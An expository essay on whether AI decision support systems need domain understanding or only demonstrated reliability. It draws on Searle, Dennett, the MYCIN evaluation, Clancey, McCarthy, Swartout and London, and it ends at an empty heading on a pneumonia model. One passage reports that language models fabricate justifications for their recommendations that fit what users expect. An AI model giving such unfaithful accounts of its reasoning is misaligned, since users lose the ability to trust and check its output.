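# Whether AI Decision Support Needs Domain Understanding or Only Reliable Performance

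## What decision support, reliability and domain understanding mean

A decision support system is a computer system that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to help choose treatments, logisticians to plan deliveries and military staffs to compare plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, traces decision support systems back to the 1970s. Early ones relied on large decision trees, branching sequences of questions to which designers gradually added knowledge of the domain. Developers now more often train a system to pick up patterns from data. A hand-built tree contained what its designers knew about the subject, but a trained system can give good answers even when nobody, including its designers, can say what those answers depend on. This has sharpened an old disagreement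 between people who think a good record is enough to justify using such a system and people who think the system must understand its domain.

Suppose a commander has to get a supply column to a forward base before dark, and a planning tool compares the roads and recommends the northern one. She does not know how the tool reached this recommendation and has no time to redo the analysis by hand. Her justification for following it might be that the tool's routes have usually worked. It might be some assurance that the tool accounts for what makes a route good or bad, such as the load a bridge will bear. Or it might be the judgment of an engineer on her staff who knows the ground and sees nothing wrong with the northern road. She could have any one of these grounds without the others.

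### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, distinguish predictions, recommendations and decisions. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones, for example that the northern road will take three hours. A recommendation suggests a specific action, such as taking the northern road. A decision is a choice that the system makes itself and that takes effect without human intervention, as when the software sends out the movement order. Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision once it is applied automatically, so the same program can be decision support in one headquarters but not in another. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws the same boundary for military systems.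 It includes cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision and excludes physical control, such as missile guidance.

The boundary is easier to define than to apply. A commander who approves each of a system's suggested routes within two seconds is formally making the decisions, but she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

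The step from prediction to recommendation also hides a value judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use prediction to mean filling in missing information, and judgment to mean settling what the possible outcomes are worth. They list automated route planning among the successes of machine prediction, which is fair as long as everyone agrees on what makes a route good. But suppose the northern road is an hour quicker and runs through a crowded town. A tool could get every travel time right and still recommend the wrong road, because the choice depends on how much an hour is worth against the danger to the people living there. Either somebody set that weight when building the tool, or the tool learned it from the routes earlier commanders chose.

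Recommendations are also harder to check than forecasts. The column's arrival time shows whether the three-hour forecast was right. But the advice implied that the northern road was better than the southern one, and nobody drove the southern road that day, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Reliability

Reliability is how often a system's output meets a stated standard of correctness over a stated range of cases. Changing the system, the standard or the range of cases can change this figure.

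In an invented example, the commander's staff look up 100 of the tool's past routes and count a route as correct if the column arrived by its deadline. In dry weather 78 of 80 routes were correct (97.5 percent), and during floods 10 of 20 were, so the tool's overall reliability is 88 percent. In a season when half the journeys take place during floods, the staff should expect about 74 percent from the same software. If they count a route as correct only when the column arrived on time and lost no vehicle to mud, the figure for the original 100 journeys may drop well below 88 percent, although the journeys themselves are unchanged. The 88 percent also does not carry over to an updated version of the tool, or to the tool used with an engineer who vetoes flooded roads, a combination that might do much better.

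"88 percent reliable" is thus incomplete without the range of cases it covers. Probasco and colleagues give a real example of that range changing, from research on finding flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily perform well on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. A shift can also happen when the system stays in the same place. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

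The same paper compares two ways of wording a forecast. A screen might display a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or it might report that in 90 percent of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. Both could come from the same data, but the longer wording states the range of cases and the standard, so a commander can ask whether today's situation belongs in that range, though she still has to judge that herself. Often there is no trustworthy figure to begin with. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

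### Senses of "understanding"

People who say that a machine does or does not understand something may mean at least four things by "understand". The first is conscious comprehension, as when a sentence makes sense to a reader. The second is having a causal model, a representation of what affects what that can be used to work out the effect of an intervention. The third is grasping the purpose of a rule, and the fourth is being able to answer "why" and "what if" questions correctly.

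The best-known argument about machine understanding concerns conscious understanding, or something close to it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a reader would infer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give similar answers. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in stories and questions, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules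 has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

One objection, the systems reply, grants that the man does not understand Chinese but says that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

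The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, a shift that the 1980 argument does not directly support. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program can produce the first without the second. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the commander does not need to wait for them to settle it. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the planning tool were a Chinese room for terrain, and gave every answer an experienced engineer would give, including those about washed-out bridges, its lack of inner comprehension could not make any route worse. Decision support depends on understanding in the functional senses, which affect what the system recommends.

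In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes "competence without comprehension", the ability to do a task well without understanding it. Before electronic computers, "computers" were clerks who needed some mathematics to do their work. Alan Turing showed how to break that work into steps so simple that none requires any idea of what arithmetic is. Dennett also finds such competence in nature. In his example from *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), a cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food, without understanding the reason for its behaviour.

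Dennett and Searle disagree about what to conclude. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he reads French less well than English, and German less well than French) but says the computer has none. Dennett thinks that a processor "sorta" understands addition, that no principled line marks where true comprehension begins, and that flat denials of comprehension become less persuasive as competence grows. His examples show that excellent performance does not require the performer to know why it works, but they do not show how well that performance will hold up in new conditions. An adding machine never needs to know what addition is for, because the rules of addition do not change. The cuckoo chick's routine works only while nests stay as they have been, and the chick cannot notice if they change. A large part of the dispute is whether a given use of decision support is more like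 the adding machine or the cuckoo.

The functional senses also differ from one another. One is having a causal model. Suppose the tool has learned from old convoy records that the northern road sees fewer ambushes, because commanders always sent an armed escort that way. A system that has learned only the association will rate the road as safe. A system with a causal model would represent the escort as the thing that keeps attackers off, and would change its rating for a column travelling without one. As long as the escorts continue, the two systems can give the same advice and build up the same record.

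Understanding a rule's purpose is a separate kind of understanding. For example, a standing order might keep heavy vehicles off the river road after rain. If the purpose is to keep trucks out of soft ground, someone who understands this will relax the order when the ground has frozen, and will apply it on a dry day when a burst pipe has soaked the verge. But the officer who wrote the order may have wanted the road clear for ambulances, which are busier in bad weather. Nobody could learn that from a model of soil, however good, because the purpose of a rule is a fact about the people who made it.

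Correct answers to "why" and "what if" questions are the outward evidence for both abilities. *Understanding Is a Process* proposes a series of tests that probe where a system succeeds and fails along different dimensions of understanding. Such answers can mislead, though, because in principle an enormous table of stored replies could provide them without containing a model of anything. A more practical problem, which Probasco and colleagues report, is that language models fabricate justifications for their recommendations, and these tend to fit what the user expects rather than the process that produced the output. A "what if" answer is probably the better evidence, since it can sometimes be tested, for example by closing the bridge in an exercise and seeing what happens.

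These definitions leave open whether trained systems understand anything. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* notes that many people think learning algorithms are concerned with prediction rather than understanding. It adds that such systems now form their own internal representations, which makes it less clear on what basis one could deny that they understand. At least for the functional senses, the question has to be investigated system by system. In this report, "domain understanding" covers those functional senses together. It means a grasp of how things in a domain depend on one another and why its rules hold, as shown by answering "why" and "what if" questions correctly and knowing when a rule fails.

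### Whose understanding, and of what

A demand that "the decision should rest on understanding" is ambiguous, because it could mean the system's understanding of the domain, the user's understanding of the domain, or the user's understanding of the system. Explainability concerns the user's understanding of the system. Its opposite is opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a system gets from input to output.

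Explainability, causal modeling and domain understanding are easily confused. A printed card that gives each road points for width, surface and past incidents is perfectly explainable, because the commander can follow every step of the sum, but it contains no causal model. A detailed simulation of terrain and vehicles might represent the causes very well and be far too complicated for her to follow. Her engineer may understand the ground thoroughly and know nothing about the card or the simulation. So making a system more explainable does not make it understand more. Nor does an explanation guarantee that the user judges better, since Probasco and colleagues cite research in which unfaithful explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

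With these distinctions in hand, four positions on the commander's question can be stated:

1. Reliability is enough: if a system's output has been correct often enough over cases like the present one, a person may follow it whatever goes on inside, as the ethicist Alex John London has argued for medicine.
2. The system must understand: without a grasp of causes and purposes, a system's past success gives too little reason to expect success in the next case.
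3. It depends on the domain: a record suffices where conditions are stable and well known, and understanding becomes necessary as they become less so.
4. Understanding must exist somewhere in the team: the system may lack it, provided that a person working with the system has it and can use it to catch bad advice.

Goldfarb and Lindsay offer a version of the third position. They sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can specify in advance what they want. Logistics and administration meet both conditions and suit automation. Strategy and command meet neither, so they expect humans to keep the advantage there. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but need difficult judgments, so machines can help if people put substantial effort into guiding and auditing them. This classification is best read as a hypothesis, because they argue from the economics of prediction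 rather than from trials of such systems. It also shows that tasks described in the same words can differ greatly in difficulty. Choosing a road for a supply column is logistics in peacetime, but the choice is much harder when an enemy is watching the roads and trying to guess which one the column will take.

The fourth position resembles the systems reply to Searle, since both credit a whole system with understanding that one of its parts lacks. Nobody in Searle's room understands Chinese, so the systems reply has to attribute understanding to the man and his papers together. The fourth position is easier to defend because the engineer in the headquarters does understand bridges. Its difficulty is practical, since what she knows has to reach the commander before the column leaves.

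## MYCIN: expert-level prescriptions without a model of disease

MYCIN was a computer program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for blood infections and then also for infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating these patients before a laboratory has identified the organism, so they use the patient's circumstances to choose drugs that cover both the likely organisms and the dangerous ones. Outside specialists judged MYCIN's choices as good as those of experts. One of its developers later detailed what its rules left out, so we can ask who, if anyone, supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

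### How the program reached a prescription

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules, which the programmers wrote with specialists in infectious disease. The first version had 200 rules. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, took rule 543, the "steroids rule", as a main example. Slightly simplified, it runs:

> If the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

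The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). The specialists estimated one for each rule.

MYCIN applied the rules by backward chaining, starting from the question and working back to the facts needed to answer it. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) sets out the steps. Every consultation began with one goal rule, whose first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring treatment. To check that condition, the program looked up the rules that could settle it, whose own conditions led to further rules, and so on. It prompted the doctor for laboratory results as soon as it needed them, but for other facts only when its rules could not supply them.

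In a consultation that Clancey reproduced, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. If the doctor answers no, one rule concludes that the patient's immune system is not suppressed. A second rule concludes from this that the patient has not received corticosteroids, so rule 543 no longer applies.

MYCIN combined certainty factors using simple arithmetic. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule assigns an organism to a certain family of bacteria, with a weight of 0.8, if it stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen. If the program's certainties for these conditions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, it takes the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty that all three are met, and multiplies this by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion. If several rules support the same conclusion, it combines their weights. It ignores hypotheses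 at 0.2 or below, so rule 543, which gives *Pseudomonas* a weight of 0.1, could not by itself make the program consider that organism.

Although these weights look like probabilities, the developers admit in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, that their attempt to justify them by probability theory was flawed. Each weight combined how likely an organism was with how risky it would be to leave it untreated. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it mixed prediction with judgment, and a doctor who weighed the risk differently could not separate the two. The exact values mattered little, though. The specialists needed only four or five degrees of strength, and the team found that they could ignore the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

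Once the program had a list of organisms to cover, a separate procedure chose the drugs.

None of these steps used a model of how disease develops. The reason behind rule 543 is that steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The specialists knew this, but the program contained only the link from steroids to the three organisms. Clancey pointed out that it did not even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. In its retrospective, the team added that a rule could record a definition, a cause or a chance association at one hospital, and that the program generally had no way to distinguish them.

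MYCIN could nevertheless correctly explain why it requested a fact. The doctor could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule that required the fact. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule in the chain. However many times the doctor typed it, the program could not explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*.

### The 1979 evaluation

The developers had already tested MYCIN on blood infections, with encouraging results. But that study was not blinded, and the specialists who judged it disagreed about the best treatments. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with at most three viral cases. The team summarized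 each case up to the point of treatment and ran the unmodified program on the summaries.

Eight people at Stanford received the same summaries: five infectious disease faculty, a fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. Their eight prescriptions, MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient actually received made ten prescriptions for each case.

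Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The table counts the first two categories as acceptable.

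| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Cases out of 10 in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
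| Student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, with 65 percent against a faculty average of 55.5 percent, and it missed no treatable pathogen. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases, only ten, as the study's main limitation.

The two columns measure different things. A prescription can work against the organism that the laboratory eventually finds and still be a poor choice. A doctor who prescribes before that result has to cover other likely organisms too, and a prescription that ignored them could turn out right by luck. A doctor could also do well on this measure by prescribing a lot of drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients missed no treatable pathogen, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can cause side effects and new infections, although doctors can stop them once they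 know the organism. Yu and colleagues used the specialists' ratings to take these considerations into account. The fifth faculty member covered every treatable pathogen but satisfied the specialists less than half the time.

One weakness of the ratings is that the specialists disagreed with one another. MYCIN failed to get majority approval in three cases, and in each it recommended penicillin alone where at least half of the specialists wanted two drugs. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of the eight specialists had also prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four rejected it because they would have added a second drug. The 65 percent therefore measures how often the specialists agreed with MYCIN, not how often its prescriptions would have worked. They agreed with MYCIN at least as often as they agreed with Stanford's own experts.

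The setup probably favoured MYCIN in one respect, because the eight people at Stanford worked from the same written summaries as the program. Unlike the doctors who had treated the patients, they could not examine anyone or notice something a summary left out. The study also did not measure how MYCIN's advice affected patients, since none received it. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a program can choose drugs about as well as specialists do without representing how the diseases work.

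Yu and colleagues gave several reasons for the strong result. The program never left out a rare disease once someone had added it, and it checked risk factors systematically. In one case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis. They also wrote that the rules reflected experienced clinicians' understanding of what various findings mean. If so, MYCIN's performance did depend on medical understanding, which the specialists had used to decide on the rules.

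### The tetracycline rule

When Clancey developed GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students from MYCIN's knowledge, he discovered that it could state MYCIN's rules but could not justify them. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), a later retrospective, gives the limit as 7 without comment. In it, Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 that asked why this rule was so hard to understand, since he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

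The reason is a chain of causes that ends in a value judgment. Tetracycline settles in a child's developing bones, which discolours the teeth and can turn the permanent ones black. People consider that undesirable, so doctors should avoid giving the drug to young children. Clancey noted that one could explain any step in more detail, down to the chemistry of how the drug binds, and that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose and what the listener already knows.

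MYCIN needed only the patient's age to apply the rule, and in ordinary cases the causal chain behind it would not have improved the advice. Clancey thought experts leave such steps out because the steps stay the same from one patient to the next. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously used. This is a problem for the claim that a system must reason from causes to deserve trust, since good doctors often seem not to.

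But doctors can go back to the causes when something looks wrong. Clancey gives the example of *Streptococcus viridans*, which normally lives in the mouth. A physician who finds it in a patient's heart will ask how it got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently.

Knowing the reason for the rule also shows when to break it. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that could kill her, and tetracycline is the only suitable drug at hand. Someone who knows that the rule protects her teeth can see that she should get the drug anyway. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it," Clancey wrote. The rule's wording does not show whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or stop her heart, which would call for opposite decisions. Military rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a military may use force, present the same difficulty because their wording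 may also leave out their purposes.

A programmer could add an exception for life-threatening infections, and a long list of exceptions might cover most of what a hospital sees. But whoever writes each exception has to anticipate the situation and know what the rule is for. Few people would have anticipated Clancey's other example, in which a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. Freak winds had carried the fungus to them. The disease itself had not changed, so an expert could fit the new cases into what they already knew about it, but MYCIN's rules could not produce the diagnosis. These examples are evidence that MYCIN would sometimes fail, but Clancey offered them as illustrations and did not count how often such cases occur.

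The missing reasons also made MYCIN's rules hard to revise. When Clancey reorganised them into a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the parts of the rules were for. A doctor updating the original program would have faced the same difficulty. MYCIN's good results therefore gave no assurance that a later version would perform as well, because someone might have changed a rule without knowing its purpose.

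### What the physician had to supply

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) described a more alarming failure in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic is working, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

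MYCIN could not compare those two processes. It could store information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not about death. Its rules went directly from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. As McCarthy pointed out, a doctor could not ask it what would happen if the patient received penicillin. The definition of domain understanding given earlier requires correct answers to such "what if" questions, so MYCIN lacked domain understanding even for the meningitis cases on which it outscored the faculty.

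The example is a little unfair, because MYCIN's developers had built it for blood infections and meningitis, and cholera is neither. But the program gave no warning that the case was outside its scope, which should worry a user. It did reject the names of bacteria missing from its list, but the cholera bacterium was on the list. The developers report that McCarthy also entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, as coming from a male patient, and the program accepted it.

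McCarthy immediately replied to his own cholera example that the physician would presumably know the diarrhoea has to be treated and would look elsewhere for how to do it. More generally, he thought MYCIN could do without common sense as long as its user had some and knew what the program could not do. This is a version of the position that understanding must exist somewhere in the team. If the program chooses the antibiotic and the doctor makes sure the patient gets fluids, their joint treatment may be sound even though the program has no concept of dying.

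How well this works depends on which knowledge is missing. Any physician can be expected to know that severe diarrhoea is dangerous. But Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for practising doctors with limited experience of particular infections, and such a doctor may not know why young children should avoid tetracycline. She could ask to see the program's rule but not the reason for it, so she would have no basis for judging whether her patient was an exception. Users are most likely to lack the same knowledge as the program in the cases where they most need its advice.

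When McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, they disagreed about how much to rely on the user. Some said yes, if someone kept it up to date with new drugs and diseases. Others said it was nowhere near ready for anything but experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

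The team planned a trial on hospital wards that could have shown how often doctors caught such mistakes, but never carried it out. MYCIN also never reached routine use, which their retrospective attributes to expensive computers, gaps in its medical coverage and an inconvenient interface. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and few physicians wanted to type that much when they could phone a specialist. MYCIN's absence from hospitals is therefore weak evidence that its lack of understanding made it unsafe. It is reasonable to presume, given what doctors know, that they would have made up for that lack, but nobody observed them doing it.

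### Clancey's second thoughts

Clancey and his colleagues originally thought of the causal and social background to a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why people had built the rule as they did and what had been wrong with the earlier version. People can give any number of such accounts, for or against the same rule, and which ones are persuasive depends on changing circumstances.

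The tetracycline rule fits this description fairly well. That the drug discolours teeth is a biological fact, but how much this matters depends on what else is at stake and who is deciding. In his earlier report, Clancey also warned about explanations that are satisfying but false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited the explanation, but the sign remained useful. A system that offered this explanation would have given a student who asked "why" a satisfying but wrong answer, without its diagnoses getting any worse.

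Causal knowledge is still useful, since a doctor needs to know how the drug affects the teeth to decide whether a dying child should have it. But attaching a reason to every rule would not have proved MYCIN's rules correct. Clancey added that replacing a general rule with the precise conditions behind it can even make a program less robust, because the program then needs more data and may fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

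He also came to think that "What Mycin Knows" was the wrong title for his printout of the rules. He wrote that a more accurate one would have described them as the team's representations of what three of its doctors knew. If he could have started again, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building a tutor around it. He would have shown them cases that it handled well, then challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it would fail and to explain why.

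## The argument that demonstrated reliability is enough

MYCIN could show a doctor the rule behind its advice but not the medical reason for the rule. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, considered this a fault that advisory programs should correct. A physician who consults a human specialist can ask whether he considered some factor and expects him to show that sound medical principles support his answer. Swartout wanted programs to meet the same standard.

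Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT. The drug digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the dose that helps is not far below the dose that poisons. The program therefore looked for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to the drug, such as high calcium in the blood, and cut the dose if it found them. It could describe these steps in English (for high calcium, it set a reduction factor of 0.75), but it could not explain why calcium mattered. Calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. Like MYCIN, the program could run without this knowledge. Swartout compared this to a cook following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

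He solved this by having a second program write the advisor. He gave the second program a domain model of causal facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and a set of domain principles for acting on them. One principle was to reduce the dose of a drug if something in the patient makes it more dangerous. The second program combined the facts and principles into working code and kept a record of how it did so. If a doctor asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, it could now explain that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

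Swartout had some evidence that users want justifications, because some of the medical students and fellows who tried the older advisor in 1979 asked why its recommendations made medical sense. But he did not analyse these sessions formally or test whether justifications led to better doses. According to the introduction to his *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, the older advisor was already excellent at adjusting doses. He argued that rules of thumb fail in unusual cases, and that a doctor who can see the reasoning has a chance to notice.

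### London's reply

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that medicine should not impose this demand on machine learning systems. Their designers do not give them a causal model, and the associations they learn may not correspond to causes, so the most accurate ones usually cannot meet it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An adviser can justify its advice by causes only where people know the causes, and in medicine they often do not.
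2. Doctors therefore already make many useful decisions from experience and association, without being able to explain them fully.
3. When doctors have relied on a plausible theory that nobody had properly tested, patients have sometimes been worse off.
4. So the choice of a medical system should depend mainly on careful tests of how well it does its task compared with the alternatives, and much less on whether anyone can explain its output.

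London accepts that Swartout's demand suits some fields. A structural engineer knows which features of a site, a material and a design determine whether a bridge will stand, can calculate the stresses to within a useful margin of error, and can tell a client which parts of the design are negotiable. Engineers can give good explanations because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, whereas doctors do not. London borrows Aristotle's comparison between the "empiric", who has long experience but no theory, and someone who has only theory. The empiric knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy, while the theorist knows that lean meat does. A complete science would include both, but if a person can have only one, Aristotle preferred the empiric's knowledge because it is more useful for action.

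Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. These examples show that a treatment can deserve trust before anyone can explain it. But a randomised trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows how. That is causal knowledge, because a doctor can use it to predict what will happen if she gives the drug. A model that has found a pattern in hospital records provides neither an explanation of how a treatment works nor evidence of its effect. The model becomes comparable to lithium only after someone has tested what happens to patients when doctors act on its output.

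London also points out that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque. Their patients tend to differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors have to judge how age or another illness will change a drug's effect, and the basis for that judgment may be unclear. Clancey found something similar when he asked physicians to justify rules they followed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, call this a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems altogether, but they note that it leaves open whether a system doctors can interpret would be better. Even an imperfect explanation from a doctor also gives her colleagues something to assess.

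The argument's most striking examples are theories that proved harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In a trial of beta-carotene supplements for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took them developed more cancer than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a reasonable theory behind them.

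The history of mastectomy is good evidence against accepting a theory in place of a test. But Swartout asked for justification in addition to good results, and that history is no argument against asking for both. London's argument is strongest when the two conflict, as when a hospital must choose between an opaque system that detects more cancers and an explainable one that misses some. Choosing the explainable system would then cause more deaths. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" without assurance of some benefit that offsets such risks.

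London also set demanding conditions for the tests. He argued that developers should state the task a system is for, as a drug's label does, and test it on varied datasets to find where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards. He therefore did not consider a high score on stored records sufficient, although people sometimes cite him as if he did.

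### Formulas against experts

Older evidence from psychology supports the idea that prediction does not require understanding. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such comparisons from psychology and medicine. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate, and the professionals were substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

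Many of these formulas add up a few weighted facts, with no theory of why those facts matter. One advantage is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a tired clinician may not. This supports London's claim that demanding understanding can lead people to prefer the less accurate adviser. It gives less support to opaque systems, because anyone can read a weighted sum.

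Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows how a broken leg limits a person should overrule the formula. Later researchers in this tradition warned that experts see such exceptions too often and lose accuracy by overruling formulas that were right. Understanding helps with exceptions if the expert can also tell which cases are exceptions.

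### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general account of why someone may believe an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a computer's output is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, a program called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe a dose is right because the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. In the formal version, the next result is more likely to be trustworthy if it comes from a reliable system than if it comes from an unreliable process that happened to get the earlier results right.

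They take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of the way they built it.
- **A history of implementations.** Earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems count for or against the new one.
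- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that the account is too vague to guide a hospital. It does not set the level of accuracy or robustness that a medical model must reach, and a model only slightly better than a very poor predecessor might count as reliable under the formal definition. He considers the account a promising research programme rather than a finished theory.

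Expert knowledge matters more in this list than the slogan "reliability is enough" suggests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail the reliabilist standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. So whether the system counts as reliable depends partly on somebody's understanding of the domain. This brings computational reliabilism close to the position that somebody in the team must have that understanding.

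Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency can replace evidence of reliability. By transparency they mean a separate program that shows how a black box reached its output, for example by highlighting part of an image, and the user needs a reason to trust that program too. Grote reports an experiment that supports their doubt, in which highlighting methods often gave much the same picture for a trained network as for an untrained one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues however that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, also don't require users to trust a second program.

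Even a justified belief does not determine what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous blood infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and think they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors still have to deliberate about the results of a reliable system. Their dose-AI example is therefore harder than it looks, because the "right" dose depends on how one balances attacking the tumour against limiting harm to the patient.

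### The pneumonia model

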